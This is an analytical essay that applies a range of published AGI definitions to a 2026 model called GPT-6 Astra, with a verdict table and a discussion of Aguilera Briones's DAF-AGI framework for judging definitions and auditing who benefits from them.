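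The society's most useful warning is that the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't show that Astra could have found it, because a stronger internal model produced it. If this distinction were ignored, a company could credit its public product with everything its unreleased models can do. The proof is better evidence that OpenAI has a system closer to AGI than Astra. OpenAI did use Astra to formalise and check the proof, which is evidence about Astra. That work is also relevant to the bet's task of converting proofs into a form that a computer can check, though the bet requires 20 papers.

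Using results from earlier GPT models also breaks this rule, but less seriously. If an older, weaker model passed a test, its successor would probably pass too, whereas a stronger model's success is very little evidence that a weaker one would pass. But the successor could still fail. GPT-4.5 fooled interrogators when the researchers gave it a humanlike persona, and nobody knows how well Astra would play the same part.

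### Astra under each definition

The table applies the definitions to GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI released it in September 2026. "Untested" means that nobody has published results covering what the definition requires, even where the outcome seems easy to guess. The last column shows the choice that most affects the verdict.

| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Verdict | Deciding choice |
|---|---|---|---|
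| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: broad ability through language | Works in language, mathematics, software and games | Met | Level: modest skill is enough |
| Levels of AGI, Emerging | ChatGPT had this rating in 2023 | Met | Level: an unskilled human |
| *Nature* comment: adequate conversation and expert-level problem solving | Its authors counted models older than Astra | Met | Autonomy: answering on request is enough |
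| Levels of AGI, Competent | No percentiles for most tasks | Untested | Tasks: no agreed list |
| Google DeepMind (2025), Genewein and colleagues, Thompson: match humans, or the median human | Strong on many written tasks, but no agreed list | Untested | Tasks and comparator |
| OpenAI: "generally smarter than humans" | No agreed measure | Untested | Comparator |
| *A Definition of AGI*: 100 percent in ten domains | No published score | Untested | Conditions: whether saved notes count as memory |
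| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*: ten faculties | No published profile | Untested | Tasks: several tests are still missing |
| Universal intelligence | Nobody can compute the score | Untested | Level: no pass mark |
| ARC Prize: learn any human skill as efficiently as people do | Near-perfect on short games in one harness | Untested | Tasks: most skills are outside the games |
| Turing's imitation game | Results from earlier GPT models only | Untested | Conditions: the judges and the time limit |
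| Coffee test and robot student test | No reported attempt | Untested | Tasks: they need a body |
| Nilsson's employment test | No sample of ordinary jobs | Untested | Tasks: all ordinary jobs |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | No reported trial | Untested | Comparator: a skilled professional |
| Metaculus, both questions | A run at the Atari game, but not the full list | Untested | Conditions: one system, with detailed fine print |
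| Mann: half of all jobs, weighted by money | No blind hiring trials | Untested | Tasks: the weighting |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2023: able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Would require a forecast | Untested | None of the five, since it measures earnings |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | Marcus counted no successes at launch; Astra has done well on games since | Not met so far | Level: four tasks at the limit of human ability |
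| OpenAI charter | Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all its work; no physical work | Not met | Autonomy |
| METR: the vast majority of non-physical work | Same Epoch AI result | Not met | Comparator: experts |
| Gubrud: essentially any phase of industrial or military operations | Same Epoch AI result | Not met | Tasks |
| Keep the Future Human and AI Futures Project: match top experts at nearly everything | Below Epoch AI's ordinary staff | Not met | Comparator |

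I can't find a definition in the table under which AGI arrived with Astra's release. Earlier models had already met all three definitions that Astra meets. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were writing about the models of 2023, and the *Nature* comment came out seven months before Astra. So AGI arrived before September 2026 under those three definitions, and under the rest it has either not arrived or nobody has checked.

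The best candidate is ARC Prize's, because Astra's ability to learn new games was the most striking thing about it. But ARC Prize said that it was not claiming AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was still lacking. Bauschard reports that Knoop sees invention as the main gap. Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar world and pursue goals in it, but nobody has shown that it can come up with new concepts or research programmes, which ARC-AGI-4 is supposed to test. The result was also not entirely new, since Franzen notes that Nvidia had reported 100 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in August with its own architecture.

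Four of the five "not met" verdicts rest largely on Epoch AI's trial, which used 11 tasks from one small employer. The small sample weakens the charter verdict less than it might seem, because a system that needs a person to repair its desk work and can't do physical work at all falls short whether an examiner counts tasks, hours or wages. Still, Epoch's research tasks may be unusually hard for AI, and Astra might be able to do most other desk work unaided. The 41.4 percent on AutomationBench gives some reason to doubt that, though a random sample of jobs would be better evidence.

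The *Nature* comment and the charter differ on autonomy. The comment accepts a system that waits for questions, like an oracle, so a model can qualify without finishing any project by itself. An examiner using the charter would have to ask how often somebody must step in. If Astra produced a flawed research article, the two sides could agree about every flaw in it, but only the charter's examiner would consider the flaws decisive.

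The disagreement about memory is over test conditions, specifically whether a system may rely on notes. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman called it a detail whether a system remembers by changing its parameters or by writing in a "scratchpad", and said that notes had worked far better than anyone expected. He cares whether the system learns from its user and adapts. Bauschard leans towards the same view, but *A Definition of AGI* bans external tools and so might give the notes no credit.

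Some of the disagreement is only about the label. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI", while Forrester says AGI has arrived and is barely competent. Both see a broad system that falls well short of doing most people's jobs reliably, and it is hard to think of a test on which they would expect different results.

Judging by the published results, none of the models released since September would change a verdict. GPT-6.2's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 still covers only short games, and no model in Epoch AI's November round met the employee standard. Running the tests that nobody has run, starting with the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*, could change more of the table than waiting for the next model.

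### DAF-AGI, a framework for judging the definitions

A table like this lists every definition as if all were equally worth consulting. Aguilera Briones called most definitions of AGI disguised stipulations, and the same paper proposes a way to judge definitions, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI). It is meant for anyone who must decide whether to adopt a definition that others wrote, such as a government drafting a rule that would take effect when AGI arrives.

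The first of the framework's two parts scores a definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public claim. The scores are ordinal, so they rank definitions as stronger or weaker without measuring by how much. They are meant to show what a definition leaves unstated, so a definition can score well without being the true one.

The second part is an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones compares a definition from a company with a stake in the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be technically sound, but there is good reason not to rely on it as a public standard.

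Aguilera Briones illustrates the framework with the simplified claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He sorts definitions into six families by what they count as an achievement. Two definitions that mention "human level" go into different families if one measures finished work and the other learning.

| Family | What counts as an achievement | Verdict on the claim |
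|---|---|---|
| Performance | Doing tasks | Certified |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Indeterminate without evidence of replacement |
| Capability ontology | Reaching a place on a scale of capabilities | Not certified |
| Psychometric | Having a profile of human abilities | Not certified |
| Skill acquisition | Learning efficiently | Not certified |
| Deflationary | Nothing, since it rejects the question | Refuses a yes-or-no verdict |

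Much of the claim's appeal comes from mixing families of definitions. "Many cognitive tasks" is an easy requirement of the performance kind. *A Definition of AGI* uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard, but requires a system to match that adult across all ten domains. Someone who hears the two phrases together may think that the systems have passed the demanding test, when they have passed only the easy one.

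The result broadly agrees with the table on Astra. In both, the claim that AGI has arrived succeeds when the definition requires only breadth and fails when it requires more. The two appear to conflict on Google DeepMind's levels. Astra meets the Emerging level, but Aguilera Briones points out that Morris and colleagues reserve the usual sense of AGI for the Competent level, so both sides can cite the "Emerging AGI" verdict.

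The count of one family out of six depends on how he drew the families, so it should not be read as a score of one-sixth. The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025, when systems still did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, so it was easy to refuse certification under skill acquisition. With Astra's results, refusing would need a better argument, probably that short games are too small a sample of human skills. The verdict under the economic family might change too, since Epoch AI's trial is some evidence about whether AI can replace workers.

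A more basic limit is that Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the claim, sorted the families and gave the scores. He acknowledges this, calls the exercise a demonstration and not a validation, and asks for independent users and for tests of whether different raters agree. Until somebody does this, the scores are one informed person's judgment. The audit is easier to reuse because most of its questions have factual answers.

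The audit's first question can't be answered for September's claims, because neither Brockman nor Huang supplied a definition. The question about interests is easier to answer. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and was about to sell it more chips, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $852 billion. ARC Prize tested Astra independently, but on its own benchmark, and declined to call the system an AGI. The same questions apply to the critics. Marcus was a party to the bet he cited against Huang, although his winnings would go to charity.
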